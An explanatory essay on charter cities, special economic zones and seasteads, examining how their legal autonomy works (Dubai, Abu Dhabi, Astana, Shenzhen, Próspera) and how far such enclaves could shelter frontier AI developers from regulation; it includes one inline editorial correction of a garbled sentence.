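# Charter cities, special economic zones and seasteads as possible havens for frontier AI

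## What are charter cities, special economic zones and seasteads?

A regulatory enclave is a bounded place that by design has, or claims to have, different rules from the territory around it. The main kinds are special economic zones, such as an industrial park where factories pay no customs duty; charter cities, such as a new city with its own commercial courts; and seasteads, such as an ocean platform whose inhabitants would answer to no government but their own. The country whose territory or waters contain the enclave is its host state. Governments and developers have mostly used enclaves to attract trade and investment. An enclave might also attract a company that wants to build powerful AI under lighter rules than it faces at home. How well it would suit that company depends first of all on where the enclave's law comes from.

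### Where each kind gets its law

A special economic zone (SEZ) is an area where the state applies different tax, customs or business rules from the rest of the country, and occasionally a separate legal system. There were more than 5,400 such zones in 145 economies in 2019, according to *The Sustainability Practices of Special Economic Zones* (2024), a note from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body. Many disappoint. UNCTAD's *Special Economic Zones*, a chapter of its 2019 investment report, lists zones that attract little investment or do little for the economy outside them. A few zones go much further than tax breaks. Dubai, for example, hired a British judge to bring common law into its financial centre, according to the charter city advocate Mark Lutter in a 2018 debate in Cato Unbound.

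A charter city is a new city governed under a founding charter that replaces much of the host state's ordinary law. How much it replaces is negotiated. In *Introduction to Charter Cities*, Mason and Lutter (2020) say the host should ideally hand over everything except criminal law, international treaties and the constitution, though they expect the first such cities to get less. The city stays under the host's sovereignty either way, which blurs the line between a charter city and a very ambitious special economic zone (SEZ). The main difference is probably breadth, since a charter city changes most rules for both firms and residents, while an SEZ changes only some rules for firms.

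A seastead is a permanent dwelling or settlement at sea that its founders intend to be largely self-governing. *Seasteading* (Friedman and Taylor 2012) describes "permanent, autonomous communities on the ocean". The founders hope to write their own law beyond the territory of any state, rather than have a state grant it. Whether the law of the sea allows this is a separate question. Even committed seasteaders have compromised on this independence. In 2017 the Seasteading Institute, which Patri Friedman co-founded, signed a memorandum for a "seazone" in the waters of French Polynesia, in effect a floating SEZ.

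SEZs and charter cities share a weakness, because whoever grants them an exception can take it back. The original charter city proposal was in large part an attempt to fix this.

### Romer's proposal

The economist Paul Romer, later a Nobel laureate, introduced the idea of charter cities in July 2009 in a TED talk, *Why the world needs charter cities*. He began with an African president who wanted to raise the subsidised price of electricity. At the old price, the power company lost money on every unit and had no reason to connect new homes. Existing customers and businesses protested, and the president gave up. Most people in the story would have gained from the new rule, but the country could not adopt it.

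A new city avoids opposition from residents who would lose from a change in rules, because nobody lives there yet. In *Technologies, Rules, and Progress*, Romer (2010) asked leaders of developing countries to pick an "essentially uninhabited" stretch of coast with room for a city of about ten million people, write new rules for it, and let people opt in. His models were Hong Kong, where millions of mainland Chinese moved to live under British administration, and neighboring Shenzhen, where the Chinese government set up market rules under its own authority.

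Romer's proposal depended on both free entry and free exit. In an early 2011 interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *Charter Cities*, he called it essential that residents be able to leave in fact as well as in law. He put much less weight on voting. He told the Center for Global Development, a Washington research group, that he wanted the officials who ran the police and the courts to be accountable to voters somewhere, but that those voters might live in Australia. Until a local democracy developed, residents of the new city would have roughly the same standing as green card holders in the United States.

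The Australians would serve as guarantor, the role that most distinguished Romer's plan from an ordinary zone. In his plan, a host country supplies the land, a source country supplies the people, and a guarantor country provides assurance that everyone will respect the charter. One country can fill all three roles, as China did in Shenzhen, but Romer thought an outside guarantor was critical for a small, poor country with a history of upheaval. Fuller, in *Charter Cities Basics*, an explainer from New York University, adds that the guarantor's role could be temporary, with a later referendum on returning the city to the host.

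His argument for this was about credibility, and he explained it with a mortgage. Nobody will lend a stranger a million dollars on a promise. The borrower gets the loan because a court can take the house if the payments stop, so giving up some control over the house allows a loan that would otherwise be impossible. In his view, Honduras was like the borrower, and anyone who might build it an airport was like the lender.

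Romer also had in mind two failed Singaporean projects. Singapore developed a large industrial park on the Indonesian island of Batam, which did well until the Indonesian government changed some of its labour regulations and, by Romer's account, made the investment unviable. At a second site, outside Shanghai, local officials who wanted tenants for a rival zone let it be known that foreign tenants might have trouble. Romer had heard that a heap of dirt blocked the road into the park and that nobody would admit to having the power to move it. Neither host seized anything. Romer called this "death by a thousand cuts", and enclaves have more to fear from it than from outright expropriation, because a charter cannot anticipate every form of obstruction.

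### Developers in place of guarantors

No guarantor came forward. *Inside Silicon Valley's dream of capitalism untethered from democracy* (Slobodian, 2023) reports that Romer courted Canada, which declined. Honduras passed a first charter city law in 2011, and Romer broke with the project the following year. Those who kept pursuing charter cities were mostly entrepreneurs and investors, and they changed the design. Mason and Lutter reject the foreign guarantor as neither desirable nor politically feasible. In their version, a private developer partners with the host state and builds the city under the host's sovereignty. Lutter gave the political reason on the Charter Cities Institute's podcast, saying that a foreign government in charge has "echoes of neocolonialism".

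The best-known product of this turn is Próspera, a zone on the Honduran island of Roatán that a Delaware company develops and runs. Like Romer's proposed city, it has new rules and voluntary entry, but it differs from his proposal in nearly every other way. Romer wanted about a thousand square kilometres, so that the city could have its own port, airport and power system and survive chaos in the surrounding area. Próspera has roughly 1,000 acres, or four square kilometres, according to Resilience's *Charter Cities Attempting to Create a New Atlantis* (2025). The company has ultimate control over Próspera's laws, whereas Romer wanted that control to belong to officials who answered to the voters of an established democracy.

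The lack of a guarantor matters most to anyone considering Próspera as a refuge. Its investors rely on treaties that let a foreign company claim compensation from a host state. The threat of such claims is a real deterrent, and they could be expensive for Honduras. But Romer intended a guarantor to keep the city running under its charter even after the host government changed its mind, whereas an arbitration tribunal mostly decides who owes whom money.

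### Colonialism by consent

Slobodian, a historian, describes Romer's scheme as "colonialism by consent, occupation by invitation". Romer had already raised the charge of colonialism himself in the 2009 talk. He said that colonialism was bad because of its coercion and condescension, whereas a charter city relies on choice, since a government chooses to host it and each resident chooses to move there. He told the Center for Global Development that if Canada let a Haitian family settle in Vancouver without making them citizens, it would not be colonising them.

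This seems right to me as a reply on behalf of the people who move, and critics and supporters have little to add to it.

 

(Correction: the sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "As a reply on behalf of the people who move, this is persuasive.")

Romer applied the test of consent to governments too. He ruled out Haiti as a host on the grounds that a government under military occupation could not agree freely. The appeal to consent is weaker for people who neither govern nor move. Lutter's history in Cato Unbound gives an early example from Madagascar, whose president met Romer in December 2008 to discuss a charter city. Anger was growing at the time over a separate plan to lease land the size of Connecticut to the South Korean company Daewoo for 99 years. The president had agreed to the lease without the consent of many of his citizens. Protests turned to riots, guards killed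 28 marchers, and he resigned. In the same debate, the geographer Sarah Moser objected to founders who accept land from corrupt and undemocratic leaders and then reject the country's laws.

### Competition, exit and voice

Supporters also argue more generally that governments would improve if they had to compete for residents. Romer (2011), in *The world's first charter city*, wanted every family to have at least a handful of cities competing to attract it. The economist Charles Tiebout gave the classic version of the argument in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Governments struggle to learn how much people value a public service, since people who expect others to pay have reason to understate its value to them. Tiebout argued that if many towns offer different bundles of taxes and services, households reveal what they want by moving.

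Tiebout's result depends on strong assumptions. People must be able to move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from. Their jobs must not tie them to a place, so Tiebout assumed they live on dividends. One town's services must also neither benefit nor harm neighbouring towns.

Friedman and Taylor (2020), in *Entry Barriers and Competitive Governance*, observe that most arguments for competition between governments treat free movement among many jurisdictions as enough, and overlook how hard it is to start a new one. Their earlier paper points out that reformers want competition in order to get better rules, but need to change the rules to get competition. Seasteading is supposed to get around this problem with technology. It would also make leaving easier. In the scheme that Lee (2010) summarises in *The Problem with Seasteading*, a platform unhappy with its shared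 police service could detach and go elsewhere. Residents can leave a charter city too, but they can't take their houses with them, and a data centre would also have to stay behind.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people respond to dissatisfaction with a firm or a state. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, protest or vote, which he called voice. Seasteaders and charter city founders rely on exit. Hirschman was less sure of it, because the people who leave first are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, and suspected that the lorries were part of the reason, because they took away customers who might have forced an improvement. Residents of a zone can leave it, but citizens of the host state who live outside have only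 voice, which Hondurans used in 2021 to elect a government hostile to the zones.

### Why AI comes into it

A frontier AI project trains or runs AI models at or near the limit of current capability. It depends on compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that run them. The rules for this work differ by place. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, while many countries have no comparable statute. A developer that finds such duties costly, or expects a regulator to forbid its plans, has a motive to move. Slobodian reports that Próspera has already pursued gene therapy and digital banking by looking for gaps in regulation.

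Tiebout's assumption that communities don't affect their neighbours fits frontier AI poorly. Much of the case for regulating frontier AI concerns harm far from the data centre, such as from a cyberattack or a biological weapon made with AI's help. Even if everyone inside an enclave consented to its AI rules, the people at risk would still be elsewhere.

Those people's governments still have some power over the project, because a good deal of law applies across borders. Suppose an American company moves its training runs to a zone on a Caribbean island. Building codes, local labour law and any AI statute that covers activity on the host's soil apply to the place, and these are the laws a zone can replace. Other laws apply to people. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so the company's American engineers remain subject to some American law. Laws can also apply to goods.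 American export rules can require a licence before anyone ships a controlled chip from one foreign country to another, even years after it left the United States. Access to a market can also bring a company under that market's laws. The AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the European Union, wherever that company is established.

A state can apply its law to people, goods or conduct outside its territory, which lawyers call extraterritorial reach. The company would still be subject to such laws after moving to the island. To escape them, it would have to hire different engineers, find chips that no foreign government controls and give up its European customers.

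## How does a zone get its own law, and what does the host state keep?

A company that moves to a zone escapes only the national laws that the host state has agreed not to apply there. States that go beyond tax and customs breaks usually replace national laws with local ones in four steps. The constitution has to allow different law in one part of the country, and a statute then sets out which national laws stop applying. An authority for the zone writes rules to replace them, and courts or arbitrators apply those rules. The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a district of banks, funds and law firms, is the easiest case to follow because its founders took each step in a separate document, nearly all in 2004.

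### Four steps in Dubai

Dubai, one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), had no power to exempt part of its territory from federal commercial law. The UAE therefore first had to amend its constitution, which lists the subjects on which only the federation may legislate. The UAE Supreme Federal Council's *Constitutional Amendment No (1) of 2003* (2004) added financial free zones to that list, including the extent of their exemption from federal law. The amendment made the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) possible but gave Dubai no right to it. The federation decides how large the exemption is and can shrink it without amending the constitution again.

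Two months later the federation defined the exemption in Article 3 of the UAE government's *Federal Law No. (8) of 2004 on Financial Free Zones* (2004), which keeps the zones subject to all federal law "with the exception of the Federal civil and commercial laws". Dubai has used this wide exception to give the DIFC its own law of contract, companies, insolvency and employment. Criminal law still applies there because nothing exempts the zones from it. The same is true of immigration law, as the legal guide Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2025* (2025) notes.

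This default matters to anyone hoping that a zone will protect them from future rules. A new federal law that is neither civil nor commercial applies in the DIFC as soon as it takes effect, without any change to the zone's own statutes. If the UAE made it a crime to train certain AI models without a licence, the ban would cover the DIFC unless the law exempted the zone.

The federal statute also requires a separate decree for each zone and lets the Cabinet set the zone's boundary. The federal government could presumably revoke the decree or redraw the boundary more easily than it could repeal the statute.

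Dubai then had to fill the gap left by the exemption. Its Ruler issued the centre's founding law, the Government of Dubai's *Law No. (9) of 2004* (2004). He also enacts the centre's main laws, while its own bodies write the detailed regulations. One of the earliest of these laws, a law of the DIFC (2004) on civil and commercial matters, cites Article 3 of the federal statute as the basis for applying DIFC law. If the federation repealed Article 3, the centre's rules would lose that legal basis.

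The last step was a court system. The DIFC Courts hear civil and commercial cases in English, under procedures familiar to English lawyers. They too rest on laws that the Ruler issues. He replaced the centre's founding law in 2021 and issued a new law on its courts in 2025. No elected parliament had to approve the 2021 law. The Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues law expanding DIFC objectives* presented it as a guarantee of the centre's independence. The law may well have strengthened the centre, but the Ruler could weaken it by issuing another law in the same way.

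### English law in Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi set up its own financial free zone, Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), in 2013 under the same federal statute, so the same federal laws apply there as in the DIFC. ADGM filled the gap differently. Its board considered a civil code on the French or German model, or writing the common law out as a set of statutes. ADGM's *Consultation Paper No 1 of 2015* (2015) instead proposed applying English common law directly, as Hong Kong and Singapore do.

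The regulations that followed adopt the common law of England "as it stands from time to time". If the UK Supreme Court changes a rule about damages for breach of contract, the rule normally changes in Abu Dhabi as well. Investors can rely on several centuries of precedent instead of guessing how a new court will read a new code. They also get some protection against a local official changing a rule during a dispute, because the people who develop English law work in London and have no stake in the outcome.

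The protection is limited because legislation overrides common law in ADGM, as it does in England, and ADGM's legislation comes from its own board or from Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi can also stop using English law in the zone. Nobody can appeal from ADGM's courts to a British one. Britain has no part in running the zone and no duty to defend it, so the use of English law does not make Britain the guarantor that Romer wanted for his charter cities.

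### Astana's constitutional zone

Kazakhstan gave its financial centre a firmer constitutional basis. The Astana International Financial Centre (AIFC) rests on a constitutional statute, which ranks above ordinary laws, and in 2017 the country amended its constitution to allow the centre a special legal regime. According to *Kazakhstan's Draft Constitution* (2026), by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, special zones elsewhere in the region mostly rest on ordinary statutes, which a later ordinary statute can override. The firm thinks a constitutional basis helps even in a country that often amends its constitution, though frequent changes weaken the signal to investors.

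Kazakhstan has since replaced its whole constitution. The new one, which took effect on 1 July 2026, again allows special legal regimes, so the centre kept its constitutional basis. But investors lost the old constitution's guarantee that ratified treaties rank above domestic laws. The new constitution leaves the application of treaties to ordinary legislation. Chatham House's *Kazakhstan referendum* (2026) warns that the wording could let domestic law override investment treaties. A foreign company would turn to those treaties if the zone's own guarantees failed.

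Inside the centre, the constitutional statute comes first, followed by acts that the centre's own bodies adopt, which may draw on English law. Kazakh law applies where neither covers a question, whereas in ADGM English law fills gaps in the local rules on contracts or damages. The centre may legislate only on a limited set of subjects, mainly civil, financial and procedural matters.

The AIFC's *Constitutional Statute of the Republic of Kazakhstan* makes the president of Kazakhstan head of the council that sets the centre's strategy. He appoints and removes the centre's governor and, on the governor's recommendation, its judges. The judges are mostly eminent British lawyers, their court is formally outside the national judiciary, and nothing suggests that they take instructions. But a company that relies on their independence is relying partly on the president's willingness not to interfere.

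The statute also exempts many of the centre's firms from corporate income tax until 1 January 2066. Kazakhstan amended the statute at least five times between 2017 and 2022. Firms running digital asset exchanges are now outside the main exemption, apparently because of an amendment of December 2022. A host state can thus keep a fifty-year guarantee in law while narrowing which firms qualify for it.

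Kazakhstan's newest regime, for the planned city of Alatau, combines even broader autonomy with close political control. The city's rules prevail over conflicting national ones, including the tax code, according to Morgan Lewis' *Kazakhstan Introduces Special Legal Regime for Alatau City* (2026). But the prime minister chairs the council that approves the most important rules, so the government keeps the power to decide when the city departs from national law.

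### Shenzhen

Shenzhen changed more than any of these zones, with far less formal independence. China's national legislature approved the rules for its first special economic zones in 1980. In 1992 it authorised Shenzhen's own legislature to make regulations for the zone. These regulations may depart from the details of national law but must respect the constitution and basic principles of national legislation. Shenzhen reports them to Beijing, which can annul them. The city has no separate common law system, and its officials belong to the same party hierarchy as officials elsewhere in China.

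Shenzhen had the support of national leaders who wanted to see whether market rules would work. In December 1987 the city auctioned the right to use a plot of land for fifty years, although the constitution still banned the sale or lease of land. Four months later Beijing amended the constitution to make such transfers legal across the country. A lawyer judging Shenzhen's autonomy from the documents in 1987 would have badly underestimated what the city could do.

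### What hosts keep

Hosts differ in what they give away, but they tend to keep the same things:

- Criminal law, along with the police and prosecutors who enforce it. The AIFC's court, for example, has no criminal jurisdiction.
- Defence and borders. Kazakhstan lets the AIFC's firms hire foreigners without work permits and offers them visas of up to five years, but the state issues the visas and receives information about the foreign staff.
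- Treaty duties. Zones in the UAE may not do anything that would put the country in breach of a treaty. This matters for sanctions, since the United Nations Charter obliges members to carry out those that the Security Council imposes.
- Rules on money laundering and terrorist financing. The UAE's 2004 statute applies the federal money-laundering law to the zones by name, and the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution of 2007 Regarding the Executive Regulations of Federal Law* (2007) adds the law on terrorism.
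- The currency and the home market. Under the 2004 statute, banks in the UAE's financial zones could not take deposits from the national market or deal in dirhams, the national currency.
- Inspection. Federal authorities in the UAE may inspect the zones and report to the Cabinet, and each zone has to publish a report on its own compliance twice a year.

Most of these powers concern harm that could spread from the zone to the rest of the country. Two companies in the DIFC can settle a contract dispute under unusual rules without affecting anyone elsewhere in the UAE. But foreign banks and regulators hold the whole country responsible for money laundering in a zone. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, kept the whole UAE, including its zones, on its list of countries under increased monitoring from 2022 to 2024.

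By this logic, a host would probably keep control of AI work it considered dangerous. It might well let a zone write its own rules on data contracts or software firms' liability. But rules about models that could help someone attack a power grid look much more like the matters hosts keep for themselves, and a host that had left them to the zone by mistake would have good reason to take them back.

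### When a zone court needs the host's help

Investors often value a zone's courts more than any other part of it. A zone court can decide a case on its own, but it usually needs the host state's officials to collect the money, because the losing party's property tends to be outside the zone. A 2026 dispute in Astana showed how much a zone's courts depend on those officials.

Naftogaz, Ukraine's state energy company, had won an arbitration in Switzerland against the Russian gas company Gazprom over unpaid fees for moving gas. With costs, Gazprom owed about $1.4 billion. On 15 May the AIFC court recognised the award, although neither company belonged to the AIFC and the dispute had nothing to do with it. Kazakhstan enforces the AIFC court's decisions as it does those of its own courts, so an order from the AIFC court could allow Naftogaz to pursue Gazprom's assets throughout the country.

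Within days the justice minister announced that Kazakhstan would not enforce the decision. In an interview reported in The Moscow Times' *Kazakhstan Will Not Enforce $1.4Bln Naftogaz Arbitration Award Against Gazprom* (2026), he said the country would not be "a transit venue" for disputes with which it had no legal connection. He added that his ministry was working on changes to the law on foreign awards.

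The court then reversed its position. On 27 May a different judge, Sir Rupert Jackson, dismissed a similar application in the AIFC Court's *Posco Co. Ltd. v Republican State Enterprise* (2026), finding that the court had no jurisdiction over it. On 7 July Lord Faulks reached the same conclusion about Naftogaz's application and set aside the May order. Naftogaz appealed and lost in November, as Forbes.kz's *Почему отказ суда МФЦА в апелляции «Нафтогаза» к «Газпрому» стал знаковым* (2026) reports.

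The evidence doesn't support the view that the court gave in to the government. The legal argument for the reversal was respectable, and it was available before the minister spoke. The constitutional statute lists the kinds of dispute that the court may hear, and the court's chief justice had called the list exhaustive in an earlier case. Jackson wrote that he had taken "no notice whatsoever" of the political debate.

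More worrying for investors, the minister announced that the state would ignore a ruling of the zone's court while that ruling still stood. Zambrana-Tévar, a law professor in Almaty, accepts in *The AIFC Court, Gazprom v Naftogaz* (2026) that the government had a legitimate concern about companies using the centre to bypass the ordinary courts. But he says it was arguably up to the courts to decide the limits of the zone court's jurisdiction, and that a government that dislikes the answer should change the law. Abu Dhabi did this in 2020, making clear that nobody could use ADGM's courts in this way. Dubai has largely accepted the practice.

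A company in a dispute with the host government would have an even harder time. The AIFC court has no jurisdiction in administrative proceedings, so a developer challenging a ministry's decision to cut off its electricity would normally have to go to the ordinary Kazakh courts. It could use the zone's court if the government had agreed to that in a contract. Otherwise its best hope would probably be international arbitration.

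### Do zones work?

UNCTAD counted thousands of zones in its 2019 investment report, up from 79 in 1975. Close to half were in China. This growth shows that governments like creating zones, but it doesn't show whether zones do any good. To measure that, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened in the same place without a zone.

Simply comparing places with and without zones is misleading, because governments don't choose sites at random. Shenzhen borders Hong Kong, which had capital, a port and manufacturers looking for cheaper labour. Shenzhen might have grown quickly under any rules that let those manufacturers in. Successful zones also tend to have governments that build roads and power lines for them. Ignoring these differences leads to selection bias, where the effects of location and government support are mistaken for effects of the zone's rules.

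Wang (2013), in *The Economic Impact of Special Economic Zones*, reduced the problem by comparing Chinese municipalities that received zones early with others that received them later. Since the government eventually chose both groups, they should be more alike than chosen and rejected places would be. Zones raised foreign investment per head by about 22 per cent on average, and did not seem to crowd out domestic investment. Wages rose by about 8 per cent and the cost of living by about 5 per cent, so real wages rose.

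These effects are substantial and are probably the best evidence that zones can work. But the government did not choose the order in which municipalities got their zones at random either, and the earliest went to promising places on the coast. Wang also found smaller benefits in the later zones, perhaps because the government had used up the best sites or because special status is worth less once many cities have it. Either explanation is discouraging for a country that hopes to copy Shenzhen today.

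Evidence from other countries is less favourable. *Toward Economically Dynamic Special Economic Zones in Emerging Countries* (Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong, 2019) studied 346 zones in 22 countries. Few zones publish reliable economic data, so the study estimated growth from 2007 to 2012 using satellite measurements of each zone's light at night. Light is a reasonable proxy for building and industrial activity, but a poor one for wages or for who receives the profits. Growth was hard to sustain after a zone's early years, and moving into high technology was often difficult. Much of what predicted growth was scale and geography. Larger zones did better, as did those within reach of the country's biggest city, though the study can't fully separate cause from selection.

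Neither study tests whether having its own legal system helps a zone succeed, which is what a charter city's founders most want to know. Nearly all the zones studied offer lower taxes, simpler customs procedures or easier investment rules, and keep the national courts and most national law. Zones with their own legal systems are too few for a statistical comparison, and the best known have had rich or determined governments behind them. The DIFC's success may show that English-style courts attract business, but it is equally consistent with Dubai attracting banks anyway, given its airport, its low taxes and a ruler willing to spend heavily.

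The same bias affects any judgement about how long a zone's autonomy will last. The DIFC has kept its separate law for more than twenty years, but this is weak evidence that the constitutional amendment and the federal statute protect it, because nobody with the power to repeal them has had much reason to. Dubai earns money and prestige from the centre. Shenzhen kept its freedoms with much weaker legal documents because Beijing wanted the results. In Batam, the host state changed the labour rules to investors' disadvantage.

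A zone's autonomy therefore lasts about as long as it serves the host. Good legal documents can still slow a hostile government down and make its actions more expensive. They work best where the host has no wish to act against the zone, so they have rarely been seriously tested. They were tested in Honduras, when a new government set out to abolish the ZEDEs, the semi-autonomous zones that include Próspera.

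## How is Próspera governed, and who has a say?

Honduras needed two attempts to create its zones. Congress passed a charter city law in 2011, but the Supreme Court struck it down the next year. Brimen and colleagues (2021), in *Creating the First Honduran ZEDE*, report that the court objected to the law's lack of democratic accountability and its exclusion of the national courts. Erick Brimen founded Honduras Próspera Inc., which develops Próspera, and his co-authors all have ties to it, so their paper is more reliable on what the zone's rules are than on whether those rules are good.

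Congress rewrote the scheme in 2013 and gave the new zones their present name, Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs). Congress repealed the ZEDE law in 2022, and Próspera's investors are now suing Honduras, but the zone's institutions are all based on the 2013 design.

### What the law gave the zones

Congress began by amending three articles of the constitution. Article 294, on departments and municipalities, now also allowed special zones. Article 303 made the zones' courts part of the national judiciary. Article 329 set out the zones' autonomy and required a two-thirds majority in Congress to change the statute that governed them. That statute, known as the Organic Law, is available in English in the National Congress of Honduras' *Official ZEDE Statute, Unofficial English Translation, and Commentary* (2013).

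Whereas the UAE had listed the kinds of federal law its zones were exempt from, Honduras listed the few national laws that still applied in a ZEDE, which covered national symbols, the territorial sea and crime. A ZEDE could replace all other national law, subject to the constitution and treaties. It could write its own law on employment, companies, schools and the environment, and was supposed to run its own police, prosecutors and prisons. The national government kept control of defence, foreign relations, elections, passports and identity documents, and a vaguer power over "sovereignty" and the "application of justice".

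These rules would have been unusually generous to an AI developer. An ordinary Honduran law requiring a licence to train large models would not have applied in a ZEDE unless two thirds of Congress agreed to extend it there. A new criminal offence probably would have applied, because Honduran criminal law already applied there.

However, Honduran workers had to make up at least 90 per cent of each employer's staff and receive at least 85 per cent of its wages, which would have been awkward for an AI laboratory. It could have met the staffing requirement by hiring many local support staff around a few foreign researchers, but the researchers' high salaries would have made the wage requirement very hard to meet. Congress had to approve any exceptions.

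### CAMP and the Technical Secretary

A national body, the Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices (CAMP, from its Spanish name), supervised all the zones. The 21-seat committee approved or rejected each zone's rules and proposed candidates for the zone's courts. It also appointed and could dismiss each zone's Technical Secretary, the official who ran the zone. Each secretary had to be Honduran by birth and served a renewable seven-year term.

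The investors argue that Honduras kept the zones under public control through these two authorities. The text of the law only partly supports this. The president appointed CAMP's first members and the National Congress ratified them, but Congress also gave CAMP the power to fill its own vacancies, so later governments had no obvious way to change its membership. In thinly populated areas, the zone's developer also nominated the Technical Secretary.

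The law let Próspera's developer nominate the zone's Technical Secretary, and it chose Tristan Monterroso, a pastor from Roatán who owned 3 per cent of the company. The investors say that he put his shares in a blind trust to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The arrangement was still uncomfortable, because a Technical Secretary also signed legal stability guarantees, in which the state promised investors that their legal regime would last for a fixed time. In March 2021 Próspera's Technical Secretary signed one with the developer on behalf of Honduras.

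CAMP's supervision of new rules was also lighter than it sounds. Under Próspera's charter, most rules counted as approved unless CAMP rejected them within 15 to 60 days. CAMP did, however, use its influence in negotiations. For example, Próspera had wanted no income tax but adopted one because CAMP feared the European Union would otherwise list the zone as a tax haven.

### From registration to a lawsuit

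To see how Próspera's own system works, suppose a Canadian firm wants to make artificial knees there under the 2021 rules and prices that Brimen and colleagues describe.

A firm first signs an "agreement of coexistence", a contract in which it accepts the zone's rules and agrees to take civil disputes to arbitration. It undergoes a background check against criminal and sanctions databases and pays a fee of $130 a year. It can then register as a company under rules adapted from American model codes.

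Next it has to decide which regulations to follow. Próspera treats nine industries as regulated, among them health, manufacturing, finance and energy. A firm in one of them has three options:

- It can do nothing. No regulator then inspects the knees in advance, but if one injures somebody the firm owes three times the damage plus the costs of the case. Its shareholders, directors and officers lose part of their limited liability too.
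- It can adopt the regulations of Honduras or of any of 30 other jurisdictions, including Canada, the United States, Singapore and Dubai. It then owes only ordinary damages.
- It can propose regulations of its own. The Technical Secretary and the zone's council decide whether to adopt them, and must open them to similar firms. The threat of triple damages lapses while they consider the proposal, and a firm that later follows the adopted rules in good faith stays free of it.

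The knee maker chooses Canadian rules because it already knows them, but Canadian inspectors don't enforce them in Próspera. The zone can enforce them itself, but it relies heavily on its residents, any of whom may sue a firm for breaking the regulations it chose. The loser pays the costs, which is meant to discourage frivolous cases but may also discourage residents with a good case and little money.

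This choice of regulation was supposed to be one of the zone's main attractions. Brimen and colleagues admit that firms were less enthusiastic about it than expected, because entrepreneurs often did not know which country's rules would suit them best. Software was not among the nine regulated industries, so an AI developer would not have had to choose. It would have faced ordinary liability for any harm it caused, and perhaps the zone's separate rules on hazardous activities.

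The firm must also buy liability insurance, so that anyone who wins a case against it can collect. The required cover ranges from $20,000 to $3 million a year, depending on the industry. If no insurer offers a policy, the developer's subsidiary sells one and may change the required terms.

Taxes are low. Próspera assumes that a tenth of a company's revenue is profit and taxes that tenth at 10 per cent. If the knee maker earns $1 million in the zone, it pays $10,000, even in a year when it loses money. Its employees pay 10 per cent on half their income, or 5 per cent overall. The Organic Law would have allowed rates of up to 16 per cent for companies and 12 per cent for individuals. Próspera also charges an effective sales tax of 2.5 per cent and an annual tax of 1 per cent on the value of land. Owners can set that value by naming a price, but they must then sell to anyone who offers it during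 the year.

Employers in Próspera have costs beyond taxes. The zone's minimum wage is 10 per cent above the national one, and employers pay a further 8 per cent of salary into an account that the worker can use for retirement, housing or medical bills. Family businesses, small firms and newly hired beginners are largely exempt.

Suppose a knee fails and a resident of the zone loses $100,000 in earnings and medical bills. He takes the firm to the Próspera Arbitration Center, whose arbitrators include retired judges from Arizona. They apply a code of common law principles that Próspera adapted from American sources. If he wins, the firm or its insurer owes him $100,000. If the firm had not adopted Canada's rules or anyone else's, it would have owed him $300,000 plus his costs. Many cases must finish within 60 days, while cases in the Honduran courts take 20 months on average.

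A firm that refuses to pay can lose access to the zone's registries, which it needs to transfer land or keep its company papers in order. If the firm's money is elsewhere in Honduras, the resident needs help from the national courts to collect it. Naftogaz faced the same problem in Astana.

The centre's impartiality is harder to judge than its speed. The developer founded it with some of the American judges, and the investors describe it as a company that the developer owns or controls. Parties may agree on another arbitrator, but otherwise the centre handles the case. This arrangement probably works well enough for disputes that don't involve the developer, but a resident with a claim against the developer would have more reason to worry.

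### How the developer earns its money

Honduras Próspera calls its main business "governance as a service". A subsidiary keeps the registries, assesses and collects taxes, and provides municipal services in return for a share of the tax revenue. The charter allows the subsidiary's contract to last up to 50 years. The subsidiary also supplies the Tax Commissioner, so the company that receives a share of the taxes employs the person who assesses them.

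The subsidiary also administers the residents' fees. In 2021, a Honduran living in the zone paid $260 a year and a foreigner paid $1,300. An e-resident, who can use the zone's registries and company law from abroad, paid $130.

Land may be worth more to the company than any of this. The company buys land, or an option to buy it, and brings it into the zone. If the zone's taxes and regulations are attractive, the land gains value, and the company can sell it, build on it or charge others for the right to build. Brimen and colleagues see this stake in the land as the best safeguard against bad government, because a company that owns most of the land profits only if people want to live and work there.

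The argument has some force, because a landlord that plans to hold land for decades has good reason to keep the courts honest and the streets safe. But it has this incentive only toward people whose choices affect the price of its land. Noise or pollution that drifts over the boundary costs the company little, unless the neighbours can make trouble. Higher land prices, which benefit the company, hurt nearby families who rent.

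The zone has so far been a small test of the theory, though the developer originally planned for a population of at least 100,000. The investors say they have raised more than $166 million. The zone grew from fewer than five acres in 2017 to roughly its present size by January 2022, and about a third of it was a beach and golf resort that the company had bought. The first office building had room for 75 workers and filled within six months. A Montessori school had six pupils in 2021 and more than 30 a year later.

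These figures all come from the company, and independent ones are scarce. The totals for residents and registered firms may overstate how many are actually on Roatán, because an e-resident may never have visited and a firm can register without opening an office there. The jobs and investments in the company's plans are even less informative, since many rest on nonbinding letters of interest.

### Who votes

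Próspera's council has nine seats. The charter changes how some of them are filled as the population grows:

| Seats | At first | Once the zone is densely populated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Technical Secretary) | CAMP, on the developer's nomination | CAMP, on the residents' nomination |
| 4 | The developer | The developer |
| 4 | Landowners | Residents |

In 2021 the developer owned all the land in the zone, so it could fill eight council seats and nominate someone for the ninth. A resident who rented a flat had no vote for the council, while a person who bought land gained a say in four seats even before the zone filled up.

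Brimen and colleagues present the later arrangement as a balance between five council members who answer to residents and four who take a longer view. Passing a rule takes two thirds of the council, or six votes, so the residents' five members would need at least one of the developer's four, and the developer's four would need two of the residents' five.

A two-thirds requirement favours whoever likes the existing rules, though, and the developer would have written those rules while it controlled the council. If residents later wanted higher land taxes or stricter building rules, four appointees of the largest landowner could block these changes indefinitely.

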